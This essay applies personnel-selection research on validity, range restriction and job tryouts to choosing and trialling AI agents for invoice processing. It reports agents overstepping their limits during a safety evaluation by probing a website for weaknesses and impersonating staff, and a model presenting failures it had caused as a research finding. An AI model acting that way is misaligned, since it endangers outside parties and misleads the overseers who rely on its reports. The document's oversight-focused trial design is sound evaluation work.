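Murphy (2023) points out in *Interpreting validity evidence* that employers almost never choose people by a single test score. In a concurrent study, staff usually first take the test after they are hired. Suppose the manufacturer hired its clerks by interview and gave them the invoice test a year later. The interviews would have narrowed the spread of test scores only to the extent that people who interview well also do well on the test. This indirect restriction is usually much milder than direct restriction.

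Hiring on an interview restricts the range of test scores less than hiring on the test itself. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much less in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, the paper behind the revised validity table. If candidates' scores on both measures have a standard deviation of 1, the paper's formula for the test's standard deviation among those hired simplifies to √(1 − q²(1 − s²)), where q is the correlation between the interview and the test and s is the standard deviation of interview scores among those hired. If the employer hires the top half of interviewees, s is 0.6. With q at 0.5, the test's standard deviation among those hired is √(1 − 0.25 × 0.64), or 0.92. Hiring the top half on the test itself would have reduced it to 0.60.

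| Correlation between the test and the hiring basis | Top 50% hired | Top 30% hired | Top 10% hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 (hired on the test itself) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

These figures are for a perfectly reliable test. Measurement errors, such as lucky guesses, reduce the effect further, because an interview a year earlier can't have selected people for their luck on the test.

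In 2006 Hunter, Schmidt and Le used this insight to build a correction for indirect restriction. It needs the two standard deviations and the test's reliability, but no record of how the employer hired its staff. Suppose a concurrent study finds a correlation of 0.25, with standard deviations of 10 for candidates and 9 for staff. Suppose also that the test's reliability among candidates is 0.80 and the criterion's reliability is 0.60.

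The first step is to separate real differences in skill from measurement error. The staff's variance on the test is 0.81 of the candidates' variance. Measurement error accounts for 0.20 of the candidates' variance, and hiring did not change that amount. The variance due to real differences therefore fell from 0.80 to 0.61, so their standard deviation fell to 0.87 of its former size, and U for real differences is 1.15.

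The analyst then removes measurement error from the correlation. Among staff, error makes up 0.20 of the test's variance of 0.81, so the test's reliability is 0.75, and 0.25 ÷ √(0.75 × 0.60) is 0.37. The direct formula with a U of 1.15 raises this to 0.42. Finally, the analyst multiplies by √0.80 to put the test's error back, because the employer will be using the imperfect test, and gets 0.37.

The method assumes that the employer's hiring criteria affect later performance only through the quality the test measures. If the interviewers also picked people for punctuality, which the invoice test doesn't measure, the estimate will be somewhat inaccurate.

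### The dispute over concurrent studies

In a typical meta-analysis of validity studies, most of the studies don't report the candidates' standard deviation. Researchers usually averaged U across the few that reported it and applied that average to the whole set. Sackett and colleagues object that these few were predictive studies, in which employers had often used the test to hire, while about 80% of the studies in such sets were concurrent.

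They give the example of a European review of mental ability tests, which had restriction figures for only 20 of its 120 studies. The reviewers applied the average U from those 20, 1.61, to every study, which raised the validity estimate from 0.40 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested current staff. They had also inferred more than half of the restriction figures from hiring rates, which means assuming that an employer who hires half its applicants hires the top half on that one test. Data from 174 colleges and universities suggest that this assumption can greatly overstate restriction. The schools made offers to an average of 62% of applicants, which would imply a U of 1.54 for scores on the SAT, an admissions test, but the actual average was 1.2.

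Three treatments of the concurrent study in the last example show what is at stake.

| Treatment of range restriction | Estimated validity |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.32 |
| Hunter, Schmidt and Le's method, with the real standard deviations | 0.37 |
| Direct formula, with a U of 1.67 borrowed from predictive studies | 0.49 |

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, reply that restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. They argue that a correlation of 0.90 between a test and the original hiring basis isn't implausible, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer isn't extreme. Together, these would leave a standard deviation of 0.63, nearly as much restriction as hiring the top half on the test itself would cause. They also argue that Sackett and colleagues underestimated restriction by relying on the 2006 method, which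 Le had helped to devise.

Sackett and colleagues accept that such cases exist. They say restriction has a meaningful effect in a concurrent study when the test correlates above 0.70 with the original hiring basis and the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer, and they find it implausible that the average study was like this. Different kinds of selection method rarely correlate above 0.50. The main exception is a new test that closely resembles the old one, for instance when a company changes its test supplier. Oh and colleagues give Sackett's conditions as 0.90 and 30%, so the two sides disagree about what the claim is. The standard deviations in Sackett's own table also support Oh's side more than the 10% condition suggests. With a correlation of 0.70, hiring the top half of applicants already reduces the standard deviation of test scores to 0.83 of its value among all applicants.

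In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues cite some direct evidence from a 1984 review of validity studies. For mental ability tests, the average observed validity was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer hadn't used the test to hire, and 0.26 in predictive studies where it had. If range restriction were severe in concurrent studies, their average should be below 0.30, not above it. The studies may have differed in other ways, so this isn't decisive.

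The largest disagreement over a single number is about the old validity estimate of 0.51 for mental ability tests. That estimate rests on a calculation that the spread of test scores among staff in a large set of US government studies was only 0.67 times the spread among candidates. Sackett and colleagues report that a later reanalysis of those studies puts this ratio at 0.86, after adjusting for the narrower range of people who apply for any one job. A newer set of similar studies gives a ratio of 0.94.

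The customer comparison in *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (Fine, 2025) provides newer evidence. The applicant groups had no range restriction, so Fine could check what a correction should have produced. Correcting the figures for existing customers would probably have overestimated validity among applicants. This favours Sackett's position, though the outcome measured wasn't job performance.

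Murphy also accepts that the older corrections were unrealistic. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, goes further and calls the use of corrected validities in selection a dubious practice. That seems too strong, since an employer wants to know how a test works among applicants. In their 2023 reply to Oh and colleagues, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues endorse correction whenever the researcher has the necessary information.

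Sackett's side has the stronger argument about borrowed corrections. Oh and colleagues show that severe restriction is possible in concurrent studies, but large corrections are justified only if it is typical. Uncorrected validities, including several of the revised ones, are still probably a little low. Under their policy of conservative estimation, Sackett and colleagues make no correction when they lack a sound basis for estimating the restriction, and they tell the client that the result is likely to be an underestimate. The deliberately low estimate is biased, but in the example it is off by 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the borrowed correction. An employer who underrates a screening test will probably rely more on the trial, which takes up some clerks' time, while one who overrates it may skip the trial.

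### Why agents bunch together

A company that screens eight agent configurations and deploys two will learn the error rates in deployment of only those two. The eight were already a select group, because developers decide which model versions to release partly on benchmark scores, and buyers draw up shortlists from public leaderboards.

If the company's own test resembles those benchmarks, it fits the case that Sackett and colleagues treat as an exception, where the new test closely matches the original basis for selection. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. At the upper end, indirect restriction could be substantial, so Oh's argument may be stronger for agents than for people.

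Old tests add a different problem, because the leading models score near the top. Suppose one agent would catch 96% of all discrepancies and another 99%. Both may well get all 20 invoices right on an easy test. The correction formulas can't help, because they rescale differences in scores, and here there are none. The manufacturer needs a test with harder invoices to tell the agents apart.

### What happened to rankings on hidden tasks

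A contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as chillers, shows both problems. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analysed how well scores on public tasks predicted scores on hidden ones. Teams could change only how the agent drew up its plan in the planning track, and only how it carried out a plan in the execution track. Every entry used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. Teams saw their scores on 11 public tasks and could submit many versions. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks involving types of equipment that the public tasks hadn't covered.

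| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Correlation between public and hidden rankings | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The public planning scores hit a ceiling at 72.73%, or eight elevenths. An entry that made only cosmetic changes to the organisers' template got this score, as did one whose prompt was about twelve times as long. Among the entries tied at this public score, hidden scores ranged from at least 54.55% to 63.64%.

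The public ranking was still a useful guide for planning. The 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.36 to 0.87, using a standard approximation. But the public scores were too high by 11.3 points on average. Choosing each team's best attempt probably explains part of the drop, because the best of many attempts is usually a lucky one. It can't explain all of it, because the organisers chose execution entries the same way and those fell by only 1.4 points.

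For execution, the retrospective concludes that public scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance, but 13 entries are too few to support that conclusion. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which has the same lead author, gives a 95% interval from about −0.64 to +0.45 and treats the result as only suggestive. The top of this interval is higher than the average validity of a structured interview. At the bottom, the entries with the best public scores would tend to do worst on hidden tasks.

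The small number of tasks adds to the uncertainty. If an entry has a 55% chance of passing each of 11 independent tasks, its score has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Luck could largely explain why the leading public entry in execution fell from 72.73% to 45.45%, while two others rose from 45.45% to 63.64%.

Range restriction may also have weakened the execution correlation, since all the entries ran on one model and came from teams that had submitted something workable. But nobody knows how widely scores would have varied among all the agents a company might consider. Without a credible U, conservative estimation means leaving the −0.13 uncorrected.

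Even the 0.69 isn't the validity an employer needs, because it is based on hidden-test scores rather than deployment outcomes, such as how many breakdowns the agents missed while working in a factory. A language model also graded both sets of tasks, so some of the agreement may come from the grader's biases.

Patel and colleagues propose that leaderboards should reward agents whose rank holds up on new tasks. Their score would be an agent's average minus penalties for an unstable rank and for uneven results across tasks. They would measure stability by holding back some tasks, by ranking agents on several types of equipment and testing them on another, and by rewording tasks, for instance changing "Chiller 6" to "Unit-CHX-06". They haven't yet set the weights or run the study, and all three checks compare tests only with other tests. The rewording check is still useful. If the manufacturer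 renames the suppliers in its work sample and its candidates' ranking changes, the original ranking meant little.

### Too few candidates

A correlation across only two deployed agents is useless because two points always lie on a straight line. Unless the agents tie on either measure, the correlation is exactly 1 or −1.

Putting all eight agents to work wouldn't help the manufacturer much. If it found a correlation of 0.33 between their test scores and later performance, the 95% interval would run from about −0.49 to 0.84. It would need about 36 agents for an observed correlation of 0.33 to be clearly distinguishable from zero, and about 70 for a good chance of detecting a true correlation of that size. Correcting for range restriction doesn't add information, because it stretches the interval along with the estimate.

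Fifty copies of one configuration give a very good estimate of its error rate but supply only one point for the correlation. Eight configurations built on two models aren't fully independent points, because those that share a model are likely to share its weaknesses. Hiring researchers dealt with small samples by combining studies from many employers. Companies that use agents could also pool their results if they all recorded configurations and counted errors the same way, though the models would keep changing.

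### What an evaluator can do about it

The easiest precaution is to keep the scores of rejected agents, because the correction formulas require the standard deviation of all the candidates' scores. The manufacturer should also record why it rejected each agent. If it chose by test score alone, the direct formula applies. If price or a supplier's security record also influenced the choice, the restriction was indirect, and the direct formula would usually correct too little. In the concurrent study above, using the real standard deviations, the direct formula gives 0.35 instead of 0.37.

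A better solution is to observe the rejected agents at work. An employer can't ask a rejected clerk to process invoices for a year, but it can give live invoices to a rejected agent and discard the output. The six configurations that the clerks have no time to supervise can run in the background on the same 2,000 invoices, and a simple program can compare their ledger entries with the clerks' final ones. The manufacturer then has error counts for all eight candidates and doesn't need to correct for range restriction among them. All eight have also processed the same invoices, which is hard to arrange for people, so none had easier work than the others.

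A weakness of such a parallel run, as of shadow trials generally, is that the agent never faces the consequences of its actions. If the manufacturer can run only some of the rejected agents, it should choose them at random, because comparing only the best scorers with the worst would inflate the correlation.

The manufacturer should report the uncorrected correlation first, along with the number of agents and the standard deviation of test scores among both the accepted agents and all candidates, so that readers can check any correction. For example, it might report that test scores and performance correlated at 0.25 among the accepted agents, that the standard deviation of test scores was 6 among those agents and 10 among all candidates, and that the corrected correlation is 0.40.

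If the manufacturer doesn't know the candidates' standard deviation, it should leave the validity estimate uncorrected and say that it is probably low. A standard deviation borrowed from a public leaderboard would be too large, because leaderboards include many weak and outdated models that the manufacturer would never have considered. Sackett and colleagues are very sceptical of general-population figures in human hiring for a similar reason.

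Range restriction affects comparisons between agents but doesn't change the accepted agent's own error count. That count can still be misleadingly low if the manufacturer chose the agent for having the fewest errors. If eight equally good agents each average ten errors a month, the luckiest will make only about six in a one-month trial, and the manufacturer should expect it to make ten the month after.

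## Running the trial: evidence from job tryouts and from agents tried on real work

Once the finance director has cut the eight configurations to two, the trials can begin. Psychologists call the closest human equivalent a job tryout. The employer hires people with little or no screening, watches them work, usually for six to eight months, and dismisses those who fall short of a standard it set beforehand. Ordinary probation is a milder version, because the employer has already screened its recruits and expects to keep most of them.

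### Where the job tryout figure comes from

The usual estimate of a job tryout's validity is 0.44, slightly above the revised figure for structured interviews. If half of all recruits would succeed and the employer keeps the half who do better in the tryout, a validity of 0.44 means about 64.5% of those kept would succeed, up from 50%.

Schmidt and Hunter made the figure well known in 1998, but it had already appeared in Hunter and Hunter's *Validity and utility of alternative predictors of job performance* (1984), which ranked job tryouts second among 11 predictors for entry-level jobs. Ability tests came first with a validity of 0.53, while reference checks had a validity of 0.26 and interviews 0.14. The tryout estimate is based on 20 correlations, compared with 425 for ability tests, and the table gives neither the number of workers nor the spread of the results. An employer therefore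 can't tell whether the validity of tryouts varies as much between workplaces as that of structured interviews.

The 2023 table of revised estimates from Sackett and colleagues leaves out job tryouts, so the 0.44 correlation for tryouts has not had the kind of re-examination that lowered the estimate for work samples from 0.54 to 0.33. It could be too high, because the supervisor who judges a tryout often rates the same worker a year later, a form of contamination that Roth and colleagues excluded from their review of work samples. It could also be too low, because the worst recruits have left by then, and the resulting range restriction lowers the correlation. It seems best to treat 0.44 as a rough guess.

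Tryouts are also expensive. The employer pays months of wages to people it will dismiss, and it bears the cost of their mistakes. Hunter and Hunter calculated that replacing ability tests with tryouts for entry-level jobs in the US government would cost $3.12 billion a year. Tryouts were the cheapest substitute they considered, and choosing people by age was estimated to cost $15.89 billion. These estimates assume that the validity of 0.53 for ability tests is accurate.

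### Whether a tryout adds anything to an ability test

In 2016 Schmidt, Oh and Shaffer updated the 1998 review. They kept its 0.44 correlation between tryout results and job performance, estimated the correlation between tryout results and mental ability at 0.66, and concluded that a tryout adds nothing to an ability test. If that is right, an employer that already tests ability pays for six months of supervision without predicting performance any better.

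The conclusion follows from the standard formula for combining two predictors. If the ability test has validity *a*, the tryout has validity *t*, and the two correlate at *c*, the best weighted combination of them has a validity of

√((*a*² + *t*² − 2*atc*) / (1 − *c*²)).

The result depends heavily on *a*, which is the number that the dispute over range restriction is about.

| Validity of the ability test | Ability test and tryout together | Gain from the tryout |
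|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (2016 update) | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 0.51 (1998 review) | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0.31 (revised estimate) | 0.44 | 0.13 |

The revised estimate reverses the conclusion. The tryout now adds a good deal to the ability test, while the ability test adds almost nothing to the tryout. The 0.66 correlation may also be too high, and if the true value is 0.40, the gain in the bottom row rises to 0.15. Schmidt and Hunter themselves credited tryouts with a gain of 0.07 in 1998, before the estimate for ability tests rose to 0.65. The claim that tryouts are redundant therefore depends on the largest of the disputed corrections being right.

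### Supervisors who lower the standard

Schmidt, Oh and Shaffer also describe how tryouts fail. Dismissing someone is unpleasant, so supervisors put up with marginal work and gradually lower the standard until almost everyone meets it. Schmidt and Hunter made the same observation in 1998 and presented it as their own experience, without figures on how often it happens. They added that employers still get some of the benefit of a tryout because they eventually dismiss clearly hopeless workers.

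A lower standard can cost a tryout most of its value, even if supervisors judge recruits just as accurately. If an employer plans to dismiss the worst 30% of its recruits, and performance in the tryout follows a bell curve, those it keeps will average 0.50 standard deviations above the mean for all recruits. With a validity of 0.44 and the $16,000 standard deviation in yearly output used earlier, the tryout is worth about $3,500 a year for each worker kept. If supervisors are willing to dismiss only the worst 5%, those who remain average 0.11 standard deviations above the mean, and the gain shrinks to about $760, although the employer has spent just as much on supervision.

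US government figures are at least consistent with this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2015 that agencies had dismissed about 3,500 employees in 2013 for poor performance, sometimes combined with misconduct. That is under 0.2% of the permanent workforce, and most of those dismissed were still on probation. Removing someone after probation typically took six months to a year, so supervisors had good reason to decide before probation ended. In *The Probationary Period* (2005), the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had already concluded that agencies were not using probation to assess employees as intended.

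A low dismissal rate may mean that standards have slipped, but it may also mean that the recruits were good or that some weak ones resigned before anyone dismissed them. A reform in New York City's schools is more informative because the rules changed while the job stayed the same. From 2009–10 the city asked principals to support each tenure decision with evidence. Loeb, Miller and Wyckoff (2015), in *Performance Screens for School Improvement*, found that the share of teachers approved at the end of probation fell from 94% to an average of 56%. Teachers are unlikely to have become so much worse so suddenly. Principals still seldom refused tenure outright. They mostly extended probation, and many of the teachers whose probation was extended then left voluntarily.

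Schmidt and Hunter suggested that managers keep weak performers after a tryout because dismissing them is unpleasant. That reason doesn't apply to an invoice agent, but others do. The manager who proposed the agent may have spent months connecting it to the ledger and promised savings to the board. That manager can blame the agent's mistakes in the trial on the warehouse, or call them a "known issue" that the next version will fix.

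### How well early work predicts later work

The best evidence on whether a trial's results predict later performance comes from teaching, because schools test pupils every year. Researchers estimate a teacher's value added, which is how much more the pupils' scores rise than their earlier results and backgrounds would suggest. One year's estimate is noisy, because a class has perhaps 25 pupils and a few of them having a bad day can lower it. The correlation between teachers' estimates in different years is usually around 0.3 to 0.5.

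*Do First Impressions Matter?* (Atteberry, Loeb and Wyckoff, 2015) followed new teachers in New York City and compared their value added in the first two years with their value added in later years. Early results predicted later ones far better than did qualifications and other characteristics that schools can see when they hire. The prediction was most reliable for the very best and very worst beginners. Many in the middle changed rank, so a school that dismissed teachers for being slightly below average would often make a mistake.

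If the correlation between years is 0.40, correcting for noise in the later year gives the first year's results a validity of 0.40 ÷ √0.40, or 0.63, well above any of the revised figures for hiring methods. The comparison slightly favors the trial year because the predictor and the criterion are both pupils' test scores, so a teacher who is good at preparing pupils for tests will do well on both.

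Staiger and Rockoff (2010) calculated in *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information* that schools using such information would get the best teaching on average by keeping only about one in five beginners after the first year. A simplified version of the calculation shows why the share is so low. It assumes that teachers' true value added has a standard deviation of 0.15, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores, that beginners' value added is 0.07 lower in their first year than it will be later, and that those the school keeps stay for another 14 years.

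| Share of beginners kept | Average value added across all teachers |
|---|---|
| 100% | −0.005 |
| 90% | 0.012 |
| 50% | 0.057 |
| 30% | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.079 |
| 10% | 0.068 |

Here 0 is the value added of an average teacher after the first year. A strict standard helps because one more year with a beginner, the result of a mistaken dismissal, harms pupils less than the 14 years with a weak teacher that follow a mistaken acceptance. If the school keeps fewer than about 20% of teachers, the gain disappears because the school is full of beginners. The calculation assumes that equally good applicants keep coming, that a high risk of dismissal doesn't put them off, and that the school can ignore the harm to those it dismisses.

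Some of these conditions are easier to meet with an agent. A high failure rate won't deter it, and the company can replace it in an afternoon. This strengthens the argument for a strict standard, although the manufacturer would soon run out of configurations to try. A human beginner's first-year performance understates how good they will become, so a fair employer makes some allowance for learning. An agent without memory makes the same kinds of mistake in its fourth week as in its first, so the same allowance would be too generous.

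### Agents on commissioned work

Several research groups have tried agents on real work that people needed done. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from online freelance projects, people compare each agent's result with a human professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. When agents improve this quickly, a rejection soon goes out of date, so an employer that turns an agent down should set a date for trying its successor.

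Scale AI, a data company that helped build the index, analysed several hundred failures from the first round. In 45.6% of them the work was below a professional standard, and in 35.7% the agent had delivered something incomplete or malformed, such as a truncated video or an empty folder. The manufacturer could catch an empty folder with an automatic check, but it would need someone who knows the work to recognise poor quality.

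The freelance marketplace Upwork ran a similar test on 322 jobs that clients had paid for and human freelancers had completed. Expert freelancers wrote five to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and labeled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*. An agent that missed one critical criterion failed the job, however well it did on the rest. Upwork also measured what it cost to have people help the agents finish.

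Both tests, like OpenAI's GDPval test of professional tasks, use jobs with a written brief and a clear end, which most employment lacks. One GDPval task, described in Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, is to write a report on an insurance claim using two field investigators' reports and some images, all of which are supplied. In the actual job, someone would first have to notice that the second investigator hadn't sent a report, and get it.

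### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has come closest to trying out agents for its own jobs. It began in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho gave some of his regular tasks to the best agents available. His *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the attempt, in which the agents failed every task.

In October his colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. It got one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

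In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders used the criteria Epoch applies to its staff, with a pass mark of 100%, meaning work Epoch could use without changes. The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

An agent that meets 65% of the criteria may have done much less than 65% of the job, as one mistake shows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A manager skimming the write-up would see a finished experiment with an interesting result. Someone would have to check the settings to discover that the limit had caused the failures,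 and by then they would have done much of the work themselves.

Epoch ran the test again with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt, and had trouble identifying the important findings.

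The 17-point gap is the closest the evidence on agents comes to showing whether a tryout adds anything to an ability test. The two models' index scores were too close to guide an employer's choice, but the work trial separated them clearly. The October pair also had close index scores. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, but Astra led in mathematics and Fable in software engineering. Astra and Fable also did about equally well on Epoch's work. Close index scores went with a tie on the job in October and a large gap in November, so Epoch couldn't have used the index to predict which result it would get.

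It is hard to say how much of the 17-point gap is luck. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and a 17-point gap is unlikely to be chance. If the standard deviation is 35 points, the standard error is 10.6 and the evidence is rather weak. Each model attempted each task only once, so we can't tell how much the same model's results would vary between attempts.

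The finding that no model passed any task also needs to be read with some care. Before the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. If evaluators remove every task an agent masters, the results will always show that it has mastered none. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch now partly automates its charts, so the trial had a positive outcome on that one task. Epoch did what an employer does when it gives an agent one part of a job and keeps the rest.

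### Anthropic's shop

Project Vend tested an agent on a whole small business. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800 in around a month. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent for this business.

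A test made of separate tasks would probably miss these failures. Any one discount may be reasonable, but the agent repeatedly gave discounts to customers who were nearly all Anthropic employees, and it resumed after announcing that it would stop.

The shop did much better in the second phase, according to Anthropic's December 2025 account. Newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them largely ended the weeks of losses. Anthropic also added a second agent, as chief executive, to control the first. It did this poorly, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were versions of Claude, so the supervisor may well have shared the shopkeeper's tendency to please.

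Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The shop's customers were also unusual, because many enjoyed trying to trick it. The project is still a good reason to let a trial of an invoice agent run long enough for small concessions to add up, and to check the running total as well as each decision.

### A trial plan for the invoice agent

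Workday advises putting agents on probation but leaves the employer to decide what that should involve. The manufacturer could write down its decisions before the first invoice arrives.

| Decision | What the manufacturer commits to |
|---|---|
| Work | Every invoice that arrives during the month, plus 100 planted ones with known discrepancies |
| Pass standard | At most 5 wrong postings per 1,000 invoices, no payment for rejected goods, and at least 95 of the planted discrepancies reported |
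| Graders | Two clerks from another office who don't know which entries the agent made |
| Rescues | A log of every time someone helps or stops the agent, with the reason and the minutes spent |
| Stopping rule | The trial ends at once if the agent contacts anyone or opens any system outside its permissions |
| Default | The agent's access expires on the last day unless the finance director signs a renewal |

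The choice of work can skew a trial before it starts. A manager who wants the agent to succeed will naturally suggest starting with the suppliers whose invoices are tidy, and the resulting error rate then applies only to those suppliers. A quiet month can also leave out rare cases. If the warehouse rejects goods five times a year, the agent may finish its trial without handling a single rejection, so the plan includes planted ones.

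It is easier to set a pass standard than to stick to it. An agent that makes nine mistakes in 2,000 invoices has an error rate of 4.5 per 1,000, so it passes. If it had made 11, it would have failed, and someone would have pointed out that two of them were very small. Any exemption for small mistakes should be set before the trial and applied to all candidates. Upwork's categories help because they define in advance which mistakes are fatal and which are merely annoying.

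The manufacturer should also decide how many attempts an agent gets. Suppose an inadequate configuration has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the team adjusts the instructions after each failure and tries again, but the adjustments make no difference, the chance of passing at least one of three trials is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The final report should include the number of versions that failed before one passed.

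The people who grade the work shouldn't be those who chose the agent. *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals* (Schoorman, 1988) studied 354 clerical workers and found that supervisors who had taken part in a hiring decision and favoured the person hired later gave that person better ratings. Supervisors who had opposed the hire but been overruled gave worse ones. Clerks who fear for their jobs may be biased against the agent, so the plan mixes the agent's work with the staff's to hide who produced each entry. The agent's own model shouldn't do the grading either, because models in Epoch's November test rated their own output above better work by people.

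The log of rescues matters because the final ledger shows only the mistakes that nobody caught. Suppose that in addition to the nine wrong postings, clerks stepped in 40 times when the agent was stuck or about to post a wrong amount. Without their help, it would have got up to 49 invoices wrong, or 2.45%, more than five times the rate in the ledger. The ledger's rate is the relevant one if the finance director plans to keep the review, but if the agent is meant to work without review, the director should expect a rate closer to 2.45%.

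The log also shows whether the agent saves any work. At four minutes an invoice, clerks would need 133 hours for all 2,000. If checking the agent takes one minute an invoice and each rescue takes 15 minutes, the total is 43 hours, which saves 90 hours. If a proper check takes three and a half minutes, because the clerk has to find the order and the receipt again, the total is 127 hours and the agent saves less than one working day. Helpful clerks tend not to record quick rescues, so the easiest way to keep the log accurate is to have the software record every change a person makes.

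The stopping rule protects people who never agreed to take part. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three incidents from October 2026 in which agents undergoing an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. The agents reached no private data. An invoice agent that writes to a supplier under a clerk's name would be a smaller version of the same problem, and the manufacturer should be able to act on it before the end of the month.

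The default when nobody makes a decision may matter more than anything else in the plan. For years, federal employees in the United States became permanent when probation ended, whether or not a supervisor had considered it. The Government Accountability Office recommended automatic reminders to prompt supervisors to decide. In April 2025 an executive order reversed the default, so employees now have to leave unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. This rule is harsh for people, because a good worker can lose their job when a manager forgets to act. The same rule does an agent no harm, and it inconveniences the manufacturer for only a few days.

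Without such a rule the agent will probably stay, because someone would have to decide to switch it off. By the end of the month it has a login and a place in the routine, and the clerks are used to doing other things. If the month produced too few difficult invoices to judge, the director can renew the access once, for a stated number of further cases and with the same permissions. When New York's principals extended the probation of teachers they had doubts about, they could count on some to resign, but an agent will keep posting invoices until someone ends the trial.

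## How long a trial must be to reveal rare failures

A month's trial gives the finance director a usable estimate of the agent's ordinary error rate. Nine mistakes in 2,000 invoices is 4.5 per 1,000, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 8.5 per 1,000. The trial is much weaker evidence about a mistake that happens once in many thousands of invoices and costs more than all the others together. For example, the agent might send $400,000 to the wrong account after a fraudster posing as a supplier provides new bank details.

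*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which followed one agent in use, found that gains in structured behaviour and changes in severe failures followed different patterns over time. An agent that makes fewer small mistakes each month may therefore be as likely as before to make a severe one.

A validity coefficient doesn't help much either, because it describes how well a test ranks candidates. Suppose one clerk in 1,000 ever makes a disastrous payment, and a test whose scores follow a bell curve always gives that clerk the riskiest score. The correlation between scores and disasters would still be only about 0.11, because the other 999 clerks' scores vary widely while their outcomes are all the same.

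### The chance of seeing a failure

If an agent fails on a task with probability *p*, it gets through that task with probability 1 − *p*. If the tasks are independent, it gets through *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that a trial of *n* tasks shows at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an agent fails on average once per 1,000 tasks, a trial of 500 tasks has about a 39% chance of revealing a failure. Otherwise, the employer sees a perfect record. A trial needs 2,995 tasks to have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure.

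These figures assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, a trial needs 5,990 tasks to give them a 95% chance of catching at least one.

| Real failure rate | Chance that 500 tasks show a failure | Chance that 2,000 tasks show one | Tasks for a 95% chance | Same, if reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 86% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
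| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 18% | 29,956 | 59,914 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 299,572 | 599,145 |

Doubling the trial makes up for careless reviewers only if every failure has the same 50% chance of being noticed. If clerks always notice a wrong amount but never notice a changed bank account, a trial of any length will miss the changed accounts. The manufacturer can measure what the clerks miss by adding some wrong entries to the pile they check and recording which ones they find. Researchers often skip this kind of check. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters.

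### What a clean record proves

If an agent completes a trial of *n* tasks with no failures, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An agent with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing the trial with no failures. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

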